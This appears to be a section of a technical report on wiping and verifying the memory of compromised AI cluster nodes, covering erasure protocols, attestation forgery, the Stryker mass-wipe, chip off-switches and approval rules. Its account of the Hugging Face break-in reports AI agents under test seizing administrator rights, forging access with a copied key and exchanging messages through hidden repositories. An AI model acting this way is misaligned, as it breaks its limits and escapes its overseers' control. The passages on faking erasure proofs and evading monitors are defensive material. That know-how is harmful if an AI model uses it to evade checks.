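Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) supplied those probabilities in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*. In their simplest protocol, the verifier fills the memory with m random blocks, then asks for one randomly chosen block at a time and times each answer. The deadline gives the machine enough time to return a block from its own memory, but not to get it from a distant helper.

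The helper can have unlimited memory and computing power, and between questions it can even rearrange what the suspect machine stores. It just can't act between a question and its answer. If malicious code keeps back s bits, its chance of surviving r rounds is at most

(1 − 1/m)^r + 2^(−s)

The second term covers the unlikely case in which the random data is a string that the machine can reproduce in full from its reduced memory. Otherwise the machine gets at least one block wrong, and each question has at least a 1 in m chance of asking for that block. This bound is loose for a large memory, since m is huge. Bursuc and colleagues also prove a tighter bound for code that keeps back more than one block's worth of bits plus one bit per block. Such code passes a round with a probability of roughly 1 − f, where f is the share of memory kept back.

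Sending random data as large as the memory is slow on a poor connection. The verifier can't simply send a short seed and let the machine expand it with an ordinary random-number generator, because a cheat could regenerate any missing block on demand. In another of their protocols, the machine uses the seed to calculate labels for the points of a network, or graph. Each label is a digest of the labels before it:

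label(v) = h(v, label(v₁), …, label(v_d))

Here v₁ to v_d are the points that lead to v. The graph still has long chains even after many points are removed. A machine that has thrown labels away must recalculate a long chain to get one back, and so misses the deadline. This version relies on treating the digest function h as perfectly random, a common idealisation in cryptography.

### Seven protocols on three small chips

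Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, ran seven of these protocols on the same hardware for the first time. They used three Texas Instruments microcontrollers, the small processors found in household gadgets and sensors, with clock speeds of 16 to 48 MHz. A laptop about a metre away acted as the verifier and communicated over Bluetooth.

Besides Perito and Tsudik's protocol and the three from 2024, they tested a 2015 refinement by Karame and Li, a 2011 graph protocol by Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs, and a faster 2014 graph protocol by Karvelas and Kiayias. The times below are in seconds and are for the fastest digest function on each chip.

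| Protocol | F5529, 2 KB | FR5994, 2 KB | CC2652, 8 KB | Share provably or nominally erased | Allows for a distant helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random data, keyed checksum (2010) | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.2 | All | No |
| Refinement of the same idea (2015) | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.3 | All | No |
| Graph (2011) | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 | All | No |
| Faster graph (2014) | 16.7 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 1/32 | No |
| Random data, timed rounds (2024) | 6.8 | 6.8 | 29.7 | 90% | Yes |
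| Graph, timed rounds (2024) | 31.1 | 13.3 | 8.7 | 90% | Yes |
| Lighter graph, timed rounds (2024) | 18.3 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 90% | Yes |

No protocol was best on every chip. Sending random data worked well on the two slower chips, which used a simple Bluetooth module, and badly on the CC2652, where every message passed through a full modern Bluetooth system. The 2011 protocol has the worst running time in theory, because its work grows with the square of the memory size, but the chips had so little memory that it was among the fastest.

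The 90 percent figure comes from 71 timed rounds, which give a cheating device at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. Gil-Pons and colleagues considered 99 percent too slow because it would take hundreds of rounds. They also rated the 2010 and 2015 protocols low on security because neither has a formal proof. Perito and Tsudik sketched a security argument for their 2010 protocol but didn't specify what the checksum function has to guarantee.

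These experiments timed the erasure of only a fixed stretch of 2 to 8 KB, on chips with 138 to 440 KB in total, because erasing more risked overwriting the running program. On the FR5994, one of the digest functions took up almost 25 KB, about twelve times as much as the test erased. A finished product would have to shrink that code or put it in read-only memory. The times are also almost no guide to how long erasing a server would take, since the CC2652 received its random data at only about 350 bytes a second.

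### The same test on an AI node

A server has far more memory than a sensor but also a far faster connection. At 100 gigabits (12.5 GB) a second, an operator could fill a node's memory in:

| Memory | Size | Time to fill |
|---|---|---|
| Eight accelerators with 192 GB each | 1,536 GB | About 2 minutes |
| Main memory | 2 TB | About 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| Cache drives | 30 TB | 40 minutes |

The accelerator memory listed for a DGX B200 is slightly smaller, at 1,440 GB, and would take just under two minutes to fill. Filling everything over one link would take about 45 minutes, plus the time for the checksum, which is acceptable for one suspect machine. Filling the accelerator memory of a 5,000-node cluster at once would require about 7.7 million GB of random data, sent at a combined 500 terabits a second, so the operator would need many verifiers or a protocol that sends only a seed.

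Checking a sample of memory is much less useful on an accelerator than on a sensor. A megabyte of malicious code takes up about one part in 1.5 million of the accelerator's memory. If the code leaves out the blocks it occupies, the verifier has to request more than 10 million blocks to cut the code's chance of escaping detection to 1 in 1,000. Assuming each request takes ten microseconds, the check takes nearly two minutes, which is feasible. But light covers three kilometres in ten microseconds, so a helper in the next rack could supply the missing blocks in time.

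The nodes in an AI cluster are tightly connected by design, so other nodes could help a suspect node fake its proof. The operator could block the suspect node's other connections at a switch that the intruder hasn't touched, or have someone unplug them. A keyed checksum over the whole memory is then the better choice, because it catches even a few missing bytes. If the other nodes are also suspect, the operator has to fill the memory of all of them at the same time.

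### Memory the test can't reach

Even a perfect result covers only the memory that the verifier managed to fill. In a server, that leaves out a lot:

- The BIOS chip and the management controller's flash hold code that the node needs in order to take part. The verifier can't fill them with random data without disabling the machine, and it often doesn't know their true size.
- Solid-state drives have spare flash that the host can't address, possibly enough in the 30 TB cache for a whole copy of a large model.
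- Network cards, switches, power supplies and storage controllers have storage of their own, which may have room for a small malicious program.
- Drivers and keys have to stay in memory during the test.
- A contractor may have added a memory chip or swapped a module for a larger one.

The first gap is the most serious because a malicious management controller can infect the new operating system afterward, even if the accelerators and drives really erase their memory and pass the test. Perito and Tsudik had in mind sensors with a few simple memories and a lockable read-only area, unlike a server, which has dozens of firmware chips.

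These protocols also have a narrower aim than NIST's erasure guidelines. Gil-Pons and colleagues note that removing malware doesn't require making old data unrecoverable by forensic methods. A single pass of random data is enough to remove a program, but a laboratory might still find traces of old data on a flash chip.

### Proposals for clusters and AI agreements

In *Memory Wipes*, the design firm Amodo examines how a memory wipe would work on NVIDIA's GB200, a system that packs many accelerators into compute trays. Amodo concludes that the operator has to wipe everything in the system simultaneously. If the operator wiped the disks one at a time, an attacker could move the data between them, and the same applies to trays whose traffic nobody can observe. Amodo also estimates where all the memory in a GB200 system is and how much of it nobody can wipe.

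Some researchers want to use memory wipes to check compliance with agreements between states or companies that don't trust each other. They worry less about malware than about a secret workload, such as a banned training run. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from MIRI, a US research institute that studies risks from advanced AI, describes devices that record a data centre's network traffic. The inspected party keeps the recordings, hands over only signed digests, and later has to show randomly chosen parts inside a secure environment. The paper includes memory wiping among its additional defences against evasion.

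Wipes work better for this purpose than for removing malware, because the things an inspector wants to remove are large. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* considers countries that hide hardware inside servers so well that a trained inspector would miss it. It accepts that some data will leak and tries to limit the rate to a few kilobits a second. It calls that rate useless for common forms of distributed training and of very little use for secretly running a model, particularly if inspectors also wipe the memory from time to time.

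At ten kilobits a second, a hidden helper would need about 25 years to send a 1,000 GB model back to a wiped node, but only 13 minutes to send 1 MB of malicious code. A bandwidth cap that defeats a secret AI workload may therefore do very little against an implant.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, came closer to a working test on accelerators. The verifier first places a large block of random data in the GPU's memory. At an unpredictable moment, it sends fresh random numbers, and the GPU has to mix them with that data and return the result. If someone has moved the data to the host's memory to free up space, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower link. The extra delay is about

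ΔT ≈ S / B

where S is the amount of data and B is the speed of the link. Fetching 10 GB at an assumed 64 GB a second, for example, would add about 0.16 seconds.

In a related experiment, Monfared and colleagues timed puzzles that need a lot of memory and computation on an NVIDIA T4, an older data-centre GPU. The puzzles took longer when a small language model was running on the same GPU, and longer still when the model used about 9 GB of memory. A hidden workload can therefore leave a measurable trace, but the researchers describe their signals as heuristic indicators, not proofs.

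They also worked on a fingerprint that uses tiny rounding differences to show which model of GPU did the calculation. It can't distinguish two GPUs of the same model. They consider this acceptable for monitoring, but it would not be for wiping a suspect node, because an identical GPU beside it could do the work.

A machine that follows the protocol will sometimes fail too. One wrong bit among the roughly 12 trillion in a node's accelerator memory changes the checksum, and a busy network can delay a correct answer past the deadline. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verifying AI agreements, warns that a failed check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a stray bit flip or a software error. A cheat can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, but an agreement that treats every fault as a violation will soon collapse. The essay recommends testing beforehand to identify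 the typical false alarms. An operator wiping its own node can simply repeat the test and retire the machine if it fails again.

### Confirming a wipe with a signature

Attestation avoids most of this work. The operator sends the node a fresh random number and starts a small, approved wiping program. The processor measures the program, which then erases what it can. The hardware signs a statement that combines the measurement, the random number and the result. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old statement. Checking the signature takes milliseconds, and the whole process may take seconds if the program uses a cryptographic erase.

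The signature shows which program ran, but the program may have received false information. The processor features that isolate a virtual machine treat devices outside the chip, including drives, as untrusted. If a malicious drive falsely reports a successful erase, the approved program passes on that report, and the operator receives a genuine signature on a false result. *AMD SEV-SNP* also notes that the host can stop a protected virtual machine at any time, so an intruder who controls the host can prevent a confirmation from arriving.

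Designers of simple devices can build erasure into the attested hardware. *PURE* (De Oliveira Nunes, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2019) extended a formally verified attestation design for small embedded systems so that it could prove updates, resets and erasures, even when malware controls all the software. The extension added only 0.4 percent to the hardware. It works on a device whose designers know every memory it contains, whereas a server has parts from many manufacturers.

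*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes extending attestation from individual parts to a whole data centre and adding physical evidence, such as footage from tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can access. This would help with wipes in particular, because the footage could show whether anyone had opened a node before the operator trusts its signature.

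### How another machine can sign for the node

A signature proves that someone used a particular key. The operator infers that the suspect node signed, but this inference fails if attackers have extracted the key from the chip, as they did in the interposer attacks.

Suppose the contractor extracted the node's attestation key during an earlier visit. When the operator orders the wipe, the compromised management controller blocks the command and forwards the fresh random number to the contractor's computer, which signs a statement that the approved program ran and finished. The signature, random number, measurement and chip identifier are correct, but the node still has all its data.

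A proof of secure erasure doesn't depend on a secret key that an attacker could steal. An outside computer could help the node cheat only by storing the random data the operator sends and returning it quickly enough, and the operator can prevent this by cutting the node's other connections. Attestation is still useful because forging it requires a stolen key, but the operator shouldn't rely on it alone for a node that a skilled attacker may have opened.

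### AMD's root key seed

Chip makers try to limit the damage from stolen keys by changing them with each firmware version. On AMD's servers, the processor holds a permanent secret, the root seed, and derives each version's signing key from it by applying a one-way function H repeatedly. In simplified form, the value for version v is

T(v) = H applied (255 − v) times to the root seed

The value for version 10 is therefore 245 steps from the seed. Someone who steals it can calculate the values for versions 9, 8 and so on by applying H again, but can't work backwards to version 11. This protection depends on the seed staying secret.

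*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only attack on Milan processors in which Muyan Shen and Yu Qin extracted the seed. They started from a firmware flaw that AMD had mentioned only briefly, in a 2021 bulletin without technical details. The firmware blocked reads of the fuses that hold the seed but did not properly block writes to them. One of Shen and Qin's methods used this to make the chip accept their own firmware under a higher version number, and another recovered the seed bit by bit.

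They reported the first flaw to AMD on 6 January 2026 and the fuse problem on 8 April. AMD asked them to keep the first one confidential until 12 May, and they have since released the source code of the complete attack.

An attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware. Shen and Qin wrote their replacement firmware through the server's management controller, which an intruder is likely to control in a compromised node. In principle, a hacker in another country could steal the seed from a Milan server and later sign its wipe confirmations from anywhere. Requiring the latest firmware, the usual remedy for a stolen key, doesn't help because the hacker can sign for any version.

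The attack does not apply to the DGX B200, which has Intel processors, and Shen and Qin demonstrated it only on Milan. An operator with Milan hosts can reject their attestation as evidence of a wipe. The operator can instead isolate a suspect node and make it fill its memory, which checks the accelerators and main memory without trusting any key. A technician can then deal with the drives and firmware chips.

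## Remote wipe in use: misuse, blocked commands and automatic alternatives

A node that reliably executes wipe commands is dangerous if an intruder can send them. On 11 March 2026, employees of Stryker, a US medical technology company with 56,000 staff, found that their work computers and phones had been wiped overnight.

### The wiping of Stryker's devices

Handala, a hacking group that researchers link to Iran, claimed the attack and said it had wiped more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices and taken 50 TB of data. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* gives a different account, from an unnamed source who spoke to the news site BleepingComputer. According to this source, the attackers took over an administrator's account in Microsoft Intune, a cloud service that companies use to manage employees' devices. They used that account to create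 a new one with the highest level of rights, and then ordered Intune to wipe almost 80,000 devices. They needed no malware, because wiping devices is a normal function of Intune.

SOCRadar, a security company that cites the same source, says the wipes ran from 5:00 to 8:00 UTC, which works out at about 440 devices a minute. Some employees wrote on Reddit that their devices went blank at around 3:30 a.m. US Eastern time (7:30 UTC), within that period, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran hacking group claims attack on med-tech company Stryker*.

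VPN Central's *Stryker confirms destructive cyberattack as Handala-linked incident disrupts global operations* points out that Stryker confirmed a serious attack without malware or ransomware, but not how many devices the attackers wiped or how they did it. Other evidence supports the claim that they used Intune. The US agency CISA issued an alert about attacks on "endpoint management systems", citing the Stryker attack as its reason (TechNadu's *CISA Urges Organizations to Harden Endpoint Management Systems*). Stryker and Microsoft contributed to the alert, which gave advice on securing Intune. The method is therefore fairly well established. The figure of 80,000 devices depends on one anonymous source, and the figure of 200,000 comes from the attackers, who had a reason to exaggerate. Investigators found no evidence of the data theft that Handala also claimed.

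The wipes apparently reached personal phones that employees had enrolled in the company's system. Some people then couldn't log in to their accounts because the wipe had removed the app that generated their login codes. An AI company could lock itself out in the same way if it managed its administrators' login devices through the same service as its other devices. At least a few recovery accounts should use devices that no remote command can erase.

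On 15 March, Stryker said it had contained the incident and was restoring its systems. More than a week after the attack, it was still restoring them and gave no completion date, according to TechTarget's *Stryker recovering after large-scale cyberattack*. The attack disrupted manufacturing and shipping, and sales representatives took orders by hand. Stryker's medical devices kept working because they did not depend on its internal Microsoft systems.

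AI clusters don't use Intune, which manages laptops and phones, but CISA said its advice also applied to other management systems. At the rate reported for Stryker, an intruder could wipe a 5,000-node cluster in about 11 minutes. The weights would survive if the owner had copies elsewhere, but work in progress would stop and staff would have to reinstall every node.

An insider can sabotage a network without stealing an account. In 2023, an engineer at the industrial gas company Messer locked its administrators out of the network and demanded $750,000. He received 32 months in prison, according to *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage* (Topping, 2026). Case records describe plans to target thousands of computers.

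### Commands that never arrive or that nobody sends

A remote wipe needs a connection to the machine. Police routinely put seized phones into shielded bags or switch them to flight mode so that the owner can't erase the evidence remotely. A thief can block a wipe of a server by unplugging its network cables, and a stolen drive has no network connection. The management system may hold the command until the machine reconnects, but a careful thief will keep it offline.

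In other cases, nobody sends the wipe command. In 2022, researchers from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, bought used US military biometric devices on eBay. The devices still held fingerprints, iris scans and names, mostly of people from Afghanistan and Iraq. A wipe function doesn't help if the owner has lost track of the device or forgotten what is on it. An AI company faces a similar risk when it returns a faulty cache drive to the manufacturer under warranty. Staff can reduce this risk by matching each drive's serial number to a record of its erasure before the drive leaves the building.

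### Recovery after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It is one of the few cases where the public can read how both sides cleaned up.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company rebuilt the compromised nodes, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, reports that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean images. Staff couldn't tell real rootkits, which are malicious programs that hide themselves, from code left behind by the agents' test, so they replaced machines on suspicion. That is reasonable when a replacement costs little, but an operator that has to buy a new $1 million server for each suspect node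 can't afford to replace machines as readily.

Rebuilding a node is also different from ordering it to wipe itself. In a cloud cluster, a separate control system discards the old virtual machine and starts a new one from a stored image. This works even if the old machine doesn't respond to commands, as long as the control system can be trusted. The agents had gained administrator rights over clusters at both companies, so replacing individual machines might not have been enough. According to the technical report it published in August, OpenAI reinstalled the nodes it knew to be compromised and also started a full rebuild of the cluster, database and storage systems.

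In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories the agents had used to exchange messages. They later cut the research systems' access to the outside network. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported shutting down every job that used the family of models mainly responsible and had locked down their weights. On 29 July it shut down another version it had missed. It moved that version's weights to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing their encryption keys. An operator can wipe or lock only the copies it knows about, and even OpenAI needed nine days to find this one.

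When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about credentials it had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them without knowing who the intruder was.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists replacing credentials en masse and rebuilding machines from fixed images among the measures that worked. This is an early judgement, published on 27 July, before OpenAI's report. The Singapore regulator IMDA gives similar advice and also recommends dividing clusters so that credentials stolen from one node give access to very little else.

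Hugging Face didn't mention checking firmware. That omission may be reasonable for virtual machines, because the cloud provider maintains the firmware underneath them. An operator that owns its servers would still have to check the firmware on their management controllers.

### Measures that work without the node's cooperation

An operator who distrusts a node can act on the systems around it or arrange in advance for the node to lose something it needs.

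| Measure | How it works | When it fails | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking credentials | Other systems stop accepting the node's passwords, keys and tokens | The intruder can make new ones, or has some that nobody listed | Interrupted jobs, some repair work |
| Cutting the network | A switch outside the node closes its ports | The intruder has a hidden modem or copies data by hand | The job stops, but the node's memory survives |
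| Cutting the power | A separately controlled power strip turns the node off | Drives keep their data, and someone on site can restore the power | The job restarts from its last saved state |
| Expiring keys | The node must keep renewing its right to use a key | The intruder copied the key or the decrypted weights earlier | None for one node, but an outage of the key service can stop them all |
| Tamper response | Sensors in an enclosure trigger the destruction of keys or the disabling of a chip | The attack stays outside the enclosure or avoids its sensors | Lost keys or a ruined accelerator |

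Revocation is usually the easiest of these, but anyone with a copy of the key that signs access tokens can issue themselves new tokens as fast as the operator cancels the old ones. OpenAI's agents copied such a key and used it to forge administrator access. An operator therefore has to replace signing keys as well as the credentials signed with them. The node's attestation key also has to be replaced, so that a forged report can't get the node readmitted.

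When the main worry is remote theft, cutting the network is a better first response than cutting the power because it preserves the contents of memory for investigators. But it also blocks later wipe commands, so the operator should keep a separate, restricted path to the node or be ready to send someone to it. Cutting the power is better if someone is at the rack with a portable drive.

Either measure is fairly cheap when the alarm is false. Training a large model normally keeps thousands of accelerators working in step, so losing one node can halt the whole job. If 40,000 accelerators stand idle for 20 minutes, the operator loses about 13,300 accelerator-hours, or $40,000 at an assumed $3 each. That is a small price for protecting a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But one false alarm a day would cost almost $15 million a year, and staff would probably start to ignore the detector.

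Expiring keys are the main defence for a machine that the operator can no longer reach. Suppose a node's key stops working T hours after its last renewal, and the node renews it whenever half that time has passed. Then:

time a cut-off node can keep using the key ≤ T

outage of the key service that every node can survive ≥ T/2

If T is 24 hours, a thief can use the key for up to a day, and the cluster can keep running through a 12-hour failure of the key service. Shortening T to one hour gives the thief much less time, but a half-hour outage can then stop some healthy nodes. The node must also be unable to keep a copy of the key or turn back its own clock. Ordinary software on a compromised host can't guarantee either, so the check has to run in hardware that the intruder doesn't control.

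### Off-switches built into accelerators

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes adding thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, to every accelerator chip. Each block performs a simple function that the chip needs, such as routing data, but only if it has recently received permission.

The block generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorizes the chip's use. The authorizer signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuitry. Someone who saves an old licence can't reuse it, because the block will ask about a different number next time. The block then adjusts its usage allowance, a:

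- when the chip powers on, a = 0
- when a valid licence arrives, a increases by a fixed amount
- with each authorized operation, a decreases by 1
- when a reaches 0, the block stops working

Petrie chose this design because no "off" signal can reliably reach chips in unknown, shielded places without an internet connection. With this design, receiving no signal has the same effect as receiving an "off" signal. A thief who unplugs the server and carries it away immediately loses the remaining allowance.

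An attacker normally has to find only one weak point. The design uses many blocks so that a thief would have to defeat most of them, without damaging the logic around them, to use the chip. Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take about 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100.

The off-switch makes a stolen chip useless, but it doesn't erase anything. If the thief also has a readable copy of the weights, they can run the model on other accelerators. So the design protects much better against chip theft and smuggling than against model theft. Petrie's stated goal is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips, and the main opponent in the threat model is a secret project with about $1 billion. Defending against a state that openly tries to unlock the chips is a more ambitious goal.

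Petrie acknowledges several other limits. It is hard to verify that a random number generator has not been rigged, and quantum computers might one day break the signatures. Someone could add a hidden flaw during design or manufacture. Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block in each chip, including some that use no cryptography, and taking apart a sample of finished chips to check them. The paper does not address who should decide whether a chip may run.

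The authorizer's signing keys are also a single point of failure for every chip that depends on them. If an attacker destroyed all copies, the chips would stop permanently. An attacker who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences. Petrie recommends backups in several regions, a different key for each batch of chips, and a rule that several independent parties must cooperate to use a key. These backups don't conflict with RAND's ban on backup keys at SL5, because it concerns the keys that decrypt weights.

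A network failure would stop legitimate users too, so Petrie suggests licences that last for days and emergency delivery by satellite or on physical storage devices. Restarting after a power cut could also be slow. A cluster of 40,000 accelerators with 1,000 blocks each would need 40 million licences before it could work again. An authorizer that signed 100,000 licences a second would take almost seven minutes to sign them all, or more than an hour if each chip had 10,000 blocks.

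### Enclosures that respond to tampering

An enclosure can also protect an accelerator from being opened. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes a secure enclosure together with a processor that monitors how the accelerator is used. The design is meant to let AI developers prove to regulators or other countries that they are keeping an agreement.

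A tamper-evident enclosure shows that somebody has opened it. Petrie and Aarne consider this sufficient for checking past behaviour, because a developer that tampered with many devices would get caught. Guarantees about the future need a tamper-responsive enclosure, which permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can extract its keys or get around the controls. Protection against theft also needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, because a tamper-evident one reveals a break-in only after it has happened.

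Neither kind of enclosure would stop the interposer attacks on its own if it covered only the accelerator, because those attacks tap the host's memory. The enclosure would have to cover the host too, or the host would have to stop handling secrets. A larger enclosure would make routine repairs, such as replacing a memory module, harder.

False alarms are costly because the damage is permanent. If a node carries $1 million of GPU hardware, each of its eight accelerators is worth about $125,000. If false alarms destroyed one accelerator per thousand each year, a cluster of 40,000 would lose 40, worth $5 million. A fault that affects many enclosures at once, such as a bad batch of sensors, would be far worse. Petrie and Aarne list rare false positives among their design goals, along with low cost, little effect on reliability and compatibility with existing cooling. As a rough guess, they consider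 a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent acceptable in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulations require it, and 20 percent with high-level political support.

A false alarm is much easier to recover from when the enclosure destroys only the keys, because the operator can inspect the node and issue new ones. This is probably the better design for an operator who wants to protect weights from thieves. Permanent disabling makes more sense when the chip's owner is suspected of cheating, since the owner could otherwise replace the keys.

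Petrie and Aarne wanted their system ready by 2027, in time for a wave of data-centre construction. They estimated that a version built into the chip would take one to four years to add to leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older accelerators in frontier development. If manufacturers had started when the report came out in April 2025, the process would have finished between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Retrofitting existing accelerators would be faster, but an attacker could more easily separate the added parts from them, and the supply chain would need extra protection.

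Changing the firmware to require regular authorization would be faster still. Both works warn that physical attacks can defeat this check, for example by briefly disturbing the chip's voltage while it verifies a signature. Petrie's built-in blocks are meant to remove this single point of failure.

### A fast wipe destroys evidence

People cleaning up after an intrusion have to weigh removing the danger quickly against finding out what happened. On 20 July, during OpenAI's investigation, staff preserved files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage, then removed them from public view. Those files contained the Hugging Face credentials that helped connect the two companies' investigations. If staff had deleted everything, it might have taken much longer to discover that the same agents were responsible.

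Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, using AI models to finish in hours work that it says would usually take days. Logs can survive a wipe only if the machines send copies elsewhere as events happen. Memory is harder to preserve. At the bank with the planted Raspberry Pi, switching off the power would have erased the evidence in memory that exposed the hidden program.

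Before wiping a DGX B200, an operator can copy its main and accelerator memory over a 100-gigabit link in less than five minutes. A compromised node might leave things out of the copy, though. The copy also contains the decrypted weights and any keys in use, so the operator has to guard it as carefully as the model itself.

Leaving evidence in place is also dangerous. On 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI test run found key material that earlier agents had left in a shared storage area and used it to regain administrator access. Investigators should move any evidence they want to keep to a separate system before they reconnect the original one.

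An intruder can also trigger an automatic wipe on purpose to remove their own traces. It makes sense for automatic systems to isolate a node and stop renewing its keys, which the operator can reverse, and for people to decide whether to erase it. An exception is a site that armed attackers are about to take over, where destroying the keys in time matters much more than saving evidence.

### Who may order a wipe

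A management service that can erase thousands of nodes in minutes is useful in an emergency, but it is also a very attractive target for saboteurs. After the Stryker attack, CISA and Microsoft advised organisations to give administrators only the rights their jobs require and to have a second administrator approve sensitive actions such as device wipes (TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*). The second approval resembles the dual authorization in the SL5 draft.

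Requiring a second person to approve wipes stops an attacker who has stolen one account, but only if the attacker can't use that account to create a second approver. The Stryker attackers reportedly began by creating a new account with more rights. Microsoft therefore recommends requiring approval for changes to administrators' roles as well as for wipes. Changes to the approval rule itself should also require approval.

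A thief can use the time that approval takes. If the contractor in the earlier example could copy the whole model in twenty minutes, and the second administrator took ten minutes to answer, the contractor would get another half of the model. Having more approvers on call helps. If each of three people has an 80 percent chance of answering within five minutes, independently of the others, at least one will do so about 99 percent of the time. Their responses are less independent at night or on holidays, when all three may be asleep. The agents moved through Hugging Face's clusters over a weekend, and the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

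The delay matters much less if one person can isolate a node immediately and only the wipe requires two people. A dishonest administrator could still isolate nodes to stop a training run, but colleagues could reconnect them without reinstalling anything.

A rate limit caps how many nodes the service will wipe in a given time. If the limit is r nodes an hour and staff notice an attack after D hours, then

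nodes lost ≤ r × D

If wipes are limited to 20 an hour and staff take half an hour to notice and step in, an intruder could wipe at most 10 nodes. Without a limit, at the rate reported for Stryker, an intruder could wipe about 13,000 devices in the same time. The limit adds no delay for an operator with a single suspect node, but a legitimate wipe of all 5,000 nodes would take 250 hours, or more than ten days. An operator could allow a larger group of approvers to lift the limit, or keep a separate emergency procedure that destroys the keys to the weights and leaves the machines intact.

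These rules need to run on a system that the cluster's ordinary administrators can't change. Otherwise an intruder who takes over an administrator's account can switch them off first. Approvals should also depend on something a person holds, such as a hardware security key, because it is easy to create more accounts. OpenAI's agents had created 22 administrator accounts by the time staff removed them, enough to approve one another's requests.
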